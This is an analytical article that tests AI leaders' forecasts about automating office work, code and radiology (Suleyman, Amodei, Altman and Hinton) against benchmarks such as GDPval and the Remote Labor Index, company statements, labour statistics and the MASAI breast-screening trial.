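The host of Decoder, whose background is in law, doubted that other fields would follow software. A computer can test code immediately by running it, but no machine can test a legal brief that way, and a lawyer who gets one badly wrong has to answer to a judge.

The objection matters because developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, an automatic test can score each attempt at almost no cost. Scoring legal drafts is slow and expensive if a lawyer has to read each one.

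Suleyman replied that code is harder to check than it seems. A program can run and still be difficult to extend, unreliable in daily use or not what the customer wanted. Judging those things takes taste and commercial sense, yet AI models have improved at them. This weakens the contrast between code and other work, but automatic tests still eliminate the worst code before anyone judges the rest. Software can find an invented precedent in a legal brief by searching a database, but it cannot determine whether an argument will persuade a particular judge.

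His second reply was that nobody can check a conversation automatically either, yet chatbots have reached "basically human-level" performance by learning from their users. When the host asked how he measured that, Suleyman said that his own AI assistant writes him a better daily summary of his emails, meetings and documents than his chief of staff can. He also said that hundreds of millions of people find chatbots useful for advice.

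This comparison is weaker because someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant will know by the end of the evening whether the advice was good, while someone who signs a contract with a faulty clause may find out years later, in a dispute, or never. People hire lawyers partly because they cannot judge legal work themselves, so their satisfaction is a poor guide for training a model to do it. Suleyman's example has the same problem, because he can see what is in the summary but not what it leaves out.

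A better answer would have been that experienced lawyers can grade legal work, as partners in law firms do every day for junior colleagues. Expert grading costs far more than running a program, so AI might improve more slowly at law than at coding, but the lack of an automatic check would not stop it. Suleyman said Microsoft is building training environments where its models can improve against "any objective that we choose". For legal work, much of the effort would go into choosing the objective and paying people to score the models' work against it.

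### What he said he had meant

Later in the same interview, released on 8 June 2026, the host read Suleyman's February forecast back to him and asked whether it was still his timeline. Suleyman said he had meant tasks, not jobs, and gave the examples of sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint presentation. Once AI does more of these, he said, people will have more time for creative work and for decisions that need judgement. He also warned of "revenge effects of efficiency", saying that earlier tools were supposed to save time but made people busier.

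The host said that if AI fully automated most of what lawyers do, legal practice would look completely different within a year even on Suleyman's reading, and he asked again whether the timeline stood. Suleyman, who had defended his use of the word "tasks", did not say yes or no. He said that people could "quibble over the timelines", whether a few years, a decade or 20 years, but that in the longer term AI would take over more and more "tasks, jobs, roles".

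The press treated this as a retreat. The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* reports him saying that AI will help people complete their tasks, a much weaker claim than that it will automate most of them. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* says he meant "mundane" office tasks, a word he had not used in February. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, counts him among several AI executives who softened their forecasts around that time.

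The charge is unfair when it comes to jobs. In the November 2025 podcast, three months before the Financial Times interview, Suleyman imagined a human lawyer joining a group chat with an AI paralegal to check facts, and a human doctor talking to a patient who had already spent half an hour with an AI doctor. The lawyer and the doctor still had jobs in that account.

The charge is fair when it comes to tasks. Emails and slides are a small part of what a lawyer or an accountant does, so automating them would not automate "most" of the work. Davis had made the same point in May, when he wrote that the tasks Suleyman had in mind were "pretty prosaic". Suleyman had suggested that AI would make diagnoses and leave doctors free to care for patients, which Davis considered a doctor's most basic professional task already.

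The host also suggested that political opposition to AI had made the whole industry change its tone. Suleyman denied that his views had changed and pointed to his book, published three years earlier, in which he warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth. The book shows that he had these concerns early, but it does not explain why his forecast had narrowed from "most" of a lawyer's tasks to emails and slides.

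At the Fortune conference in December 2026, Suleyman forecast that AI models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", "likely in '27, but certainly by '28". Lichtenberg calls this "slightly roomier" than the February version. The deadline is up to 16 months later, and "many, if not most" is a lower bar than "most". But Suleyman now expects AI to outperform people rather than match them. The new forecast no longer mentions automation and covers only AI's ability.

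| Date | Occasion | What he forecast | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Silicon Valley Girl | Human-level performance at most tasks | "Quite likely" within five years |
| November 2025 | Silicon Valley Girl | "Significant structural disemployment" | 2050 |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | Machines better than people at most work | Within 20 or 30 years, perhaps much sooner |
| February 2026 | Financial Times | Full automation of most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 |
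| June 2026 | Decoder | Automation of more and more tasks, jobs and roles | No date |
| December 2026 | Fortune conference | Better than human-level on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks | "Likely" 2027, "certainly" 2028 |

In December he also said that AI systems would become "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste". In June he had described judgement as something AI would leave to people. If AI acquires it too, far fewer jobs will survive the automation of their tasks than his answer on Decoder implied.

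### Three readings, and the tests that bear on the first

The February forecast could mean that AI will be able to do most office tasks in tests, that firms will have handed those tasks over to AI, or that the jobs will be gone. Suleyman's words fit the first two readings, while the third comes from the headlines.

OpenAI created GDPval to measure the first kind of claim. Experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal document or building a spreadsheet, and supply the files a colleague would need. A model and a human professional each complete the task, and other professionals in the same field compare the results without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's version at least as good as the human's. OpenAI sells the models it tests, but blind grading makes it harder to favour them.

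Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, created the Remote Labor Index to test AI agents on whole freelance projects that people had already been paid to complete. An agent receives the original brief and files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. Reviewers then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

When the two tests came out in autumn 2025, the best models were approaching the quality of professionals' work on GDPval, but AI agents failed almost all of the freelance projects. Newer models have improved on both.

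One reason for the gap is that whoever writes a well-specified task has already done part of the work. "Write a memo on whether this lease allows subletting" is a clear request with an obvious source. A real client is more likely to say that she wants to get out of her lease. Her lawyer has to find out why, notice which documents are missing and realise that subletting is only one of the options. GDPval measures how well AI does a task after a professional has defined it.

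The tests also cover different kinds of work and score it differently. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve design, video or 3D modelling, while most GDPval tasks produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. A model can do well on GDPval by matching one person's work, including that person's mistakes, whereas a single missing file can make a Remote Labor Index project useless to the client.

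The chance that an AI system completes a project without a mistake also depends on the project's length. If the system gets each of n steps right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of getting each step right | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

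A system that gets 95 percent of short tasks right would complete only about a third of projects with 20 such steps. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never notices them. A system that checks its own work will do better, and one that builds on an early mistake may do worse.

The same table shows why low project scores can be a poor guide to future performance. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 95 to 99 percent, the share of 20-step projects that succeed more than doubles, from 36 to 82 percent, even though the gain would look small on a test of short tasks. The early failures on the Remote Labor Index are therefore weak evidence about what AI will be able to do by August 2027.

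METR directly measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, mostly in software. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, then estimate the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Hinton's seven-month doubling rate is based on this kind of measurement. A 50% success rate falls well short of "fully automated", and because AI is strongest at software, the results probably overstate its ability to do the work of a project manager or a marketing department.

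GDPval is the closest of these tests to "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", and its results support Suleyman's forecast. The Remote Labor Index is closer to "fully automated" because the AI works without human help, and its first results were far from what he predicted. Neither test measures the share of a lawyer's or an accountant's working hours that AI could take over, and "most" is useful in the forecast only if it refers to that share.

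### What can be settled by August 2027

The first reading can be settled by the deadline if someone fixes the rules before then. A workable procedure would have five steps:

1. List the regular tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and estimate how many hours a week each one takes.
2. On 11 August 2027, give examples of every task to the best AI systems on public sale, with the information that a new employee would have.
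3. Have professionals compare the results with human work without knowing which is which.
4. Count a task as one AI can do if they rate its work as good as the human version, or better, at least half the time.
5. Call the forecast right if those tasks make up more than half of the hours in each occupation.

Suppose a lawyer spends 15 hours a week drafting, 10 on research, 8 with clients and 7 negotiating or in court. If AI passes on drafting and research, it can do 25 of the 40 hours, or 62.5 percent, and the forecast is right for lawyers. If it passes on research but not drafting, the figure is 25 percent and the forecast is wrong. The test would need many examples of each of the longest tasks, because the result on one of them can decide whether the forecast holds. The information AI is given matters as much. It will probably pass if the testers write a perfect brief for every task, which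 would repeat GDPval, but it may not if they give it the client's first email instead.

The second reading is much harder to settle, because nobody keeps a record of who or what does each task in each firm. Surveys can show whether companies use AI, but not how much of the work it does. A law firm that uses it once a month to shorten a letter and one that has stopped drafting by hand may both answer yes. It would be more useful to ask lawyers and accountants how many hours they spent on each task in a recent week, how many they spent on it two years earlier, and how long they now spend checking what AI produces.

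Even without such a survey, the starting point makes rapid automation unlikely. Angelo cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that found lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI for particular tasks, such as reviewing documents, with small gains in productivity. Tom's Hardware cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95 percent of companies' uses of generative AI had no measurable effect on profit and loss, and a PricewaterhouseCoopers report in which 55 percent of chief executives saw no benefit from AI tools. Profit is a poor measure of automation, since a firm can automate a task and pass the saving on to its customers, but these figures date from around the time Suleyman spoke and do not suggest that companies were about to automate most of their office work.

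Worldwide employment in call centres, Hinton's main example, has fallen by only about 2 percent a year, which gives a rough idea of how quickly AI can take over work. Companies can automate tasks without cutting staff, so the number of jobs may understate the change. But if AI had taken over most of the work even in this field, employment would almost certainly have fallen much more. With eight months left, the second reading will probably prove false for all four occupations Suleyman named.

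Suleyman himself described the delay between testing a model and using it. On Decoder he said that Microsoft's new reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was about as good at coding as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmarks. Microsoft was better placed than most companies to put the model to work quickly because it had built it, but Suleyman said the company had not yet used it widely and that there was "still lots more work to do".

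Official employment statistics can settle the third reading, at least as it appeared in headlines. If most lawyers and accountants are still at work in August 2027, the claim that AI would replace every white-collar job within 18 months was false. A sharp fall in employment in the four occupations would be hard to explain unless AI had automated much of the work, although a recession could also cause one.

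Anyone scoring the February forecast should use its original date, whatever Suleyman has said since. The December version, which predicts only what AI will be able to do, has a deadline of the end of 2028.

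## Forecasts by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on code and entry-level jobs

Suleyman expects other office work to follow software. Eleven months earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made a forecast about software itself, with deadlines that have now passed. His second forecast, about entry-level office jobs, runs until 2030. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed vaguer worries about the same jobs and said in May 2026 that he had been wrong.

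### "90 percent of the code"

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), the moderator asked Amodei whether AI would let people do more or leave them on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei answered with the example of programming. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

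The first deadline therefore fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026. The second forecast was weaker, since "we may be" states only a possibility, whereas "I think we'll be there" is a prediction. Fortune (2025) kept the "may" in its article that week but dropped it from the photo caption, which stated that AI would write all the code within a year. The article also said that the predicted change could kill thousands of jobs. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, expected AI to write 20 to 30 percent of code.

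Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to other people's and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as people still had to do these tasks. He expected AI systems to take over "all those little islands" of human work eventually, but gave no date.

He also did not say whether he meant code at Anthropic, at the leading AI companies or worldwide, and people who later scored the forecast made different assumptions.

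### How it looked when it fell due

After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, about the forecast, and Claude graded it "F (Failed Prediction)". Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reaches finished products. Claude is a weak source, but the developer Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, also gave the forecast only partial support. He told The Information he would not be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 percent of the code for the parts of a website or app that users see.

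Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to particular companies. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

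Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, checked the forecast a little over seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI wrote about 90 percent of code on a minority of teams and something like 50 percent of merged code (code added to the shared codebase) across the company. The company-wide share was nearer to 90 percent if single-use scripts were also counted.

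The post also turned Amodei's range into a probability. "Three to six months" suggests he thought the event about 65 percent likely by the sixth month. It had not happened by then, so his Brier score is 0.65², or 0.42. A 50 percent forecast would have received a better score of 0.25. Redwood's own estimate was 9 to 15 months.

That estimate held up. In late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Claude had written all 22 changes he submitted to the shared code one day and all 27 he submitted the day before. Anthropic therefore reached 90 percent between one and five months after the September deadline, and reached "essentially all" on time.

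The forecast was much less accurate outside the AI companies. A Fortune (2026) article, also from January, put AI's share of code at 20 to 40 percent in most other businesses, up from almost nothing three years before. Yet Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), published twelve months after the forecast, concluded that AI probably did generate more than 90 percent of the lines written that day. The blogger who wrote it had expected to laugh at the forecast.

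Both figures could be right, though neither is a count. Suppose a country's firms write 100 lines of code and AI writes 30 of them. Then people who could not program before use AI to make small apps for themselves, which adds 600 lines. AI has now written 630 of the 700 lines, or 90 percent, but the firms' programmers are writing as many lines as before. Daring Fireball similarly argues that AI is producing apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built.

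By late 2026 the forecast was true of Anthropic, and Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code. There is still no comprehensive count of how much code AI writes elsewhere.

### What followed when AI wrote the code

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI therefore handled roughly one change in eight alone, although it wrote most of the lines. Both figures can be true because one counts lines and the other counts changes. If AI writes 95 lines of a 100-line change and an engineer writes the other five, AI has written nearly all the code, but the change still needed a person.

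Amodei made a later forecast at Davos in January 2026, when he said that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of what software engineers do. That would be January 2027 at the latest. Unless the figure has risen a great deal in the last few months, one change in eight is far short of that.

How much faster engineers work when AI writes the code depends on how much of their time went into writing it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the limit: the part of a job that nobody has sped up sets a ceiling on the whole. If engineers spent a share f of their time writing code, and AI takes over a share a of that writing at no cost in time, then

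speed-up = 1 / (1 − f × a)

| Share of time spent writing code | AI writes 90% of it | AI writes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Cherny says in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that typing code used to take up perhaps half his day, with the rest spent talking to users, planning and finding bugs. On those figures, an AI that wrote all his code would only make him twice as productive. Redwood likewise guessed that 90 percent AI code would make engineers less than twice as productive. Amodei, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, said in autumn 2025 that teams had become roughly ten times more productive. That would follow only if writing code had been nine tenths of the job, or if AI had sped up the other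 parts as well. Calculating the gain from coding time alone can underestimate it, since AI also helps with planning and finding bugs, or overestimate it, since people lose time reading code they did not write.

Two studies from 2026 measured output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer, meaning proposed changes submitted for colleagues to check, did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not junk. But the same share of twice as many changes means twice as many reversals, and the title points to another limit, the people who have to review all the code. Developers ordered to double their output can also do so partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and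 a count of pull requests cannot separate that from real gains.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang avoided some of this by measuring AI's effect on software releases and downloads as well as on coding. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures describe the same developers, each release now took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Even when a developer writes a feature in a morning, somebody still has to test it and decide whether to release it, and customers may not want another app.

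Forecasts of job loss depend heavily on how the labour saving is measured. If "90 percent of the code" is treated as a labour saving of s = 0.9 in the employment formula, (1 − s)^(1 − e), with an elasticity of e = 0.5, employment falls by 68 percent. If output is instead measured in releases, and the same staff now make 1.3 times as many, s is only 0.23 and employment falls by 12 percent.

Amodei never claimed that engineers would lose their jobs in proportion to the share of code written by AI. In September 2025 he complained that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". A month later he said that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code needs "just as many software engineers", or possibly more. Cherny told Platformer, shortly before June 2026, that his team could not hire good engineers fast enough. He accepted that some companies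 would need fewer engineers, and that coding was "solved" only for the fairly simple codebases he works on, since big customers such as NASA still see the model make mistakes. He also predicted "100 times more engineers", but he was counting everyone who uses AI agents to write code, which on his own team already includes the designer and the product manager.

### Half of entry-level jobs

Amodei's second forecast appeared in Axios's *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025. In Axios's paraphrase, he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, which puts the window at May 2026 to May 2030. Axios also quoted him directly on a scenario it called very possible, in which AI has cured cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

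The word "could" makes the forecast hard to refute, but it is otherwise more specific than Hinton's, with a population, two thresholds and an end date. The thresholds do not fit together well. Raising US unemployment from its recent level of around 4.2 percent to 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed people, and raising it to 20 percent would take about 27 million. If those people were half of all entry-level office workers, there would have to be 20 million or 54 million such workers to begin with. The Burning Glass Institute counts only about 32 million white-collar jobs in the country across all levels of seniority. Wider definitions give a bigger total, but 20 percent unemployment would still require AI to take many senior jobs too, or to cause a recession that reached other kinds of work.

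Axios described job losses that would start with hiring. Firms would stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace existing staff with AI. Amodei thought companies would move from using AI to help workers to using it instead of them in "as little as a couple of years or less". This rested on a forecast he had made at the Council on Foreign Relations, that in two to four years AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. He put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent", one of the few probabilities anyone in this debate has offered. He had also said that the most divisive outcome for society would be for AI suddenly to take half of all jobs at random, because half the population would get the message that they were useless. Eleven weeks later he was warning of something similar, with the losses falling on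 the young.

Some accounts overstated Amodei's forecast. Fortune (2025) dropped "entry-level" and said he had forecast the end of half of all white-collar jobs, and Mousicos wrote "all white-collar jobs". Jim Farley, the head of Ford, did make a prediction that broad, saying that summer that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S.", according to Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025).

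### What Amodei said in 2026, and when

| Original date | Occasion | What he said about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Axios interview | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs, 10 to 20 percent unemployment, one to five years |
| September 2025 | Axios summit in Washington | The same half, and soaring unemployment |
| January 2026 | Essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI as a "general labor substitute for humans"; a possible lasting underclass |
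| 5 May 2026 | Briefing with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase | The part of a job that AI cannot do expands; disruption still possible |
| June 2026 | Call for government action | Lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he was avoiding specific predictions about scale and instead writing about "unusually painful" disruption.

Amodei changed his argument in May 2026. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he appealed to the Jevons paradox. Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei applied this to office work. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he argued, the 10 percent left to people "kind of expands to be 100%" of what they do, which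 makes them ten times as productive. That keeps everyone employed only if demand also grows tenfold, which Hinton expects of health care but not of most other work. Amodei was assuming such growth in general, with no more measurements than Hinton had.

He also gave a reason to doubt it. AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, he said, and a system under unusual strain may produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption". New demand takes years to appear, while a firm can stop hiring in a week. His optimism lasted about a month, and in June he was calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*).

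A second set of remarks by Amodei circulated in May 2026 but is older. On 19 May an Indian news agency distributed a Fox News interview with him, which Punjab Kesari's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of "serious employment crisis"* (2026) carries at length. In it, he warns of a "serious employment crisis" and says, in roughly these words, that he would not be surprised "to see big effects" begin within one to five years. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* had already quoted the interview on 20 April, and it is probably much older than that. In it, Amodei says AI has reached the level of a smart college student, whereas in early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models were starting to do doctoral and professional work and had gone beyond that in code. The policy ideas in the Fox News interview, measuring the effects first and taxing AI companies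 later, also match those in his Axios interview.

News stories reported the same interview again in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) presented it as news on 3 November and dated it 19 May. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) used the same phrases on 25 November. Counting five years from that date gives November 2031, eighteen months after the real deadline.

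Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers, and there was no occupation in which Claude handled every task. He conceded that hiring of young people in the most exposed roles had softened. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". If he is right, the rise that Amodei warned of would have to happen between July 2027 and May 2030. McCrory's forecast is useful because it has a date and concerns a number that the government publishes every month, although "because of AI" leaves room for argument.

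### Altman's admission

Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney by video in late May 2026 that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). He no longer foresaw a "jobs apocalypse", but he thought the risk had been worth raising and that it "still may" come about.

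It is hard to say how wrong Altman was, because he had never given a figure. Moneywise pairs his admission that he was wrong with his remark on a 2025 podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", which has no number or date. He was also not a leading pessimist. In May 2025, Axios presented him as the optimistic reply to Amodei, quoting a line from his 2024 essay about how a lamplighter would marvel at today's prosperity.

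Altman attributed his mistake to people caring about dealing with people. He had let an AI answer his messages under the label "this is Sam's AI", but had gone back to answering some himself. This is thin evidence about entry-level work, because colleagues who want to hear from the head of the company may not mind whether a person or an AI prepares a spreadsheet. The delay in adoption explains the missing job losses at least as well, and on that explanation the losses would still come, but later.

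### Who gains from a forecast

Critics have suspected AI executives of exaggerating for as long as they have made these forecasts. Amodei himself told Axios that critics reply, "You're just hyping it up." CNN's Ramishah Maruf, in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*, pointed out that his company sells the technology he was warning about. A product that could replace half of a firm's junior staff is worth a great deal to the firm and to investors. Redwood found a smaller but better documented case in the claim about Anthropic's code, where Amodei had a reason to imply both that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. Journalists repeated the phrase "absolutely true" but missed the qualification that followed.

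Amodei says the companies building AI owe the public honesty about "what is coming". He also proposed a "token tax", under which perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue would go to the government for redistribution. He remarked that this was against his economic interest, which would be true if the tax became law. Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars, but that assumes very high AI sales. A 3 percent tax raises $1 trillion only after the companies have taken in about $33 trillion, roughly what the whole US economy produces in a year.

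AI companies also have reason to reassure people, because they need the public's goodwill and regulators' permission. When Altman said there would be no jobs apocalypse, Reuters had just reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing within weeks, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman had said in February that firms were "AI-washing" layoffs, blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and in March Senator Mark Warner had urged AI executives to temper their comments. Amodei made his Jevons remarks beside the head of a large bank, at an event for the financial firms he hopes to sell to, while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Lichtenberg leaves open whether Amodei had changed his mind or was speaking differently to a different audience. The debate was still going on in August 2026, when Amodei published a long post defending how Anthropic talks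 about AI's risks, which Fortune (2026) called the big AI news of the weekend.

A motive that explains both the alarm and the reassurance cannot show which of them is true. A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. For example, if a listener thinks mass job loss is 20 percent likely, and an executive would be 90 percent likely to warn of it if it were coming and 60 percent likely if it were not, the warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 27 percent. If the executive would be 90 percent likely to give the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. A forecaster's self-interest makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast evidence for the opposite.

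Some statements deserve more weight than others by this test. McCrory contradicted his own chief executive and used official statistics that anyone can check. Cherny, who runs a coding product, volunteered that it still fails on large codebases. Redwood trusts Anthropic's precise published figures and distrusts Amodei's offhand ones, which seems a sensible way to treat any company's figures.

Amodei and Altman see models before the public does, and both have been better at predicting what AI can do than what employers will do with it. Even their forecasts of capability have a wide margin of error. Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", and that he would not have predicted the particular direction of code. An error of that size is small in a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the period covered by a forecast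 of three to six months.

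## Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

In 2016, Hinton made a forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He allowed up to ten years for it to come true, a period that ended in October 2026. Sceptics often bring it up when he warns about office jobs.

### What he said in Toronto

Hinton made the forecast at a conference on machine learning and business, held in late October according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. His reason, according to a near-verbatim version in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by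 Hinton?*, was that software "can get a lot more experience" than a doctor. He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down.

The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling. Almost ten years later, he distinguished Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his prescription that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription also depended on how hospitals buy software, how many scans doctors order and what other work radiologists do. Hinton's only remark on any of this was that "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

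Hinton repeated the forecast to The New Yorker. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him as saying that he had made it at a hospital and that "it did not go down too well". In June 2026 he again called it "just a lecture at a hospital" and said he had not thought of it as a public statement. He may well have also said it at a hospital, but he was filmed saying it on stage at a conference in Toronto.

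The two deadlines were therefore October 2021 and October 2026. Hinton has since admitted that he got the timing wrong, so the five-year forecast was wrong. If "completely obvious" means a probability of 95 percent, his Brier score for that forecast is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

### What AI can do with a scan

The ten-year forecast is harder to judge, because "do better than radiologists" could mean finding one disease in one kind of image or reading any scan the emergency department sends.

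AI does well at the first. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. Some match or beat trained radiologists at a particular reading task. Narayanan doubts that AI will suddenly put everyone out of work, but in a 2025 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he said that, as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a single task at which human radiologists beat AI.

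Most products, however, look for only one thing. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from his 2026 book on AI in health care, describes a demonstration of software for arm fractures. The software detected a break in the radius, one of the two forearm bones, but missed another an inch away in the ulna because its makers had not trained it on that bone. A hospital that wanted wide coverage would have to buy dozens of such products, each costing up to tens of thousands of dollars a year.

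Radiologists also interpret an image using other information about the patient. Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, remembers that at the start of the AIDS epidemic, a faint smudge on a chest X-ray could be nothing in one patient and a deadly pneumonia in another. Radiologists often have to compare a new CT scan with, say, an ultrasound from four months ago and an MRI from two years ago to judge whether a lump has grown or only looks different on another machine.

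Newer products detect more kinds of abnormality. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software that finds and locates several, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) describes it as one of the first such products built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular uses. Software that drafts the report is further behind. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers a chest X-ray product from Aidoc, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for a competitor in November. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

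### AI in breast screening

The best trial evidence comes from breast screening, where the question is narrow and the number of scans is very large. European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (The Lancet, January 2026). They randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI scored each scan first. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

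| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

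The first row shows the trial's main measure, the interval cancer rate. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI system no worse if its rate was at most 20 percent higher than the standard one. The AI system's rate was 12 percent lower, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so it passed. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) attributes the 12 percent reduction to AI, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

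The gain in sensitivity is more solid, but it needs careful interpretation. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which agrees with the 29 percent increase that Kohli reports from an earlier analysis. Yet AI prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have been noticed within two years. Some of the women with these cancers gained valuable time, and others may have had unnecessary treatment, but two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish the two groups.

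AI also cut the number of readings by 44 percent. The maximum possible reduction was 50 percent, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial compared two radiologists with one radiologist who had AI, so it is strong evidence for AI assistance but did not directly test AI alone.

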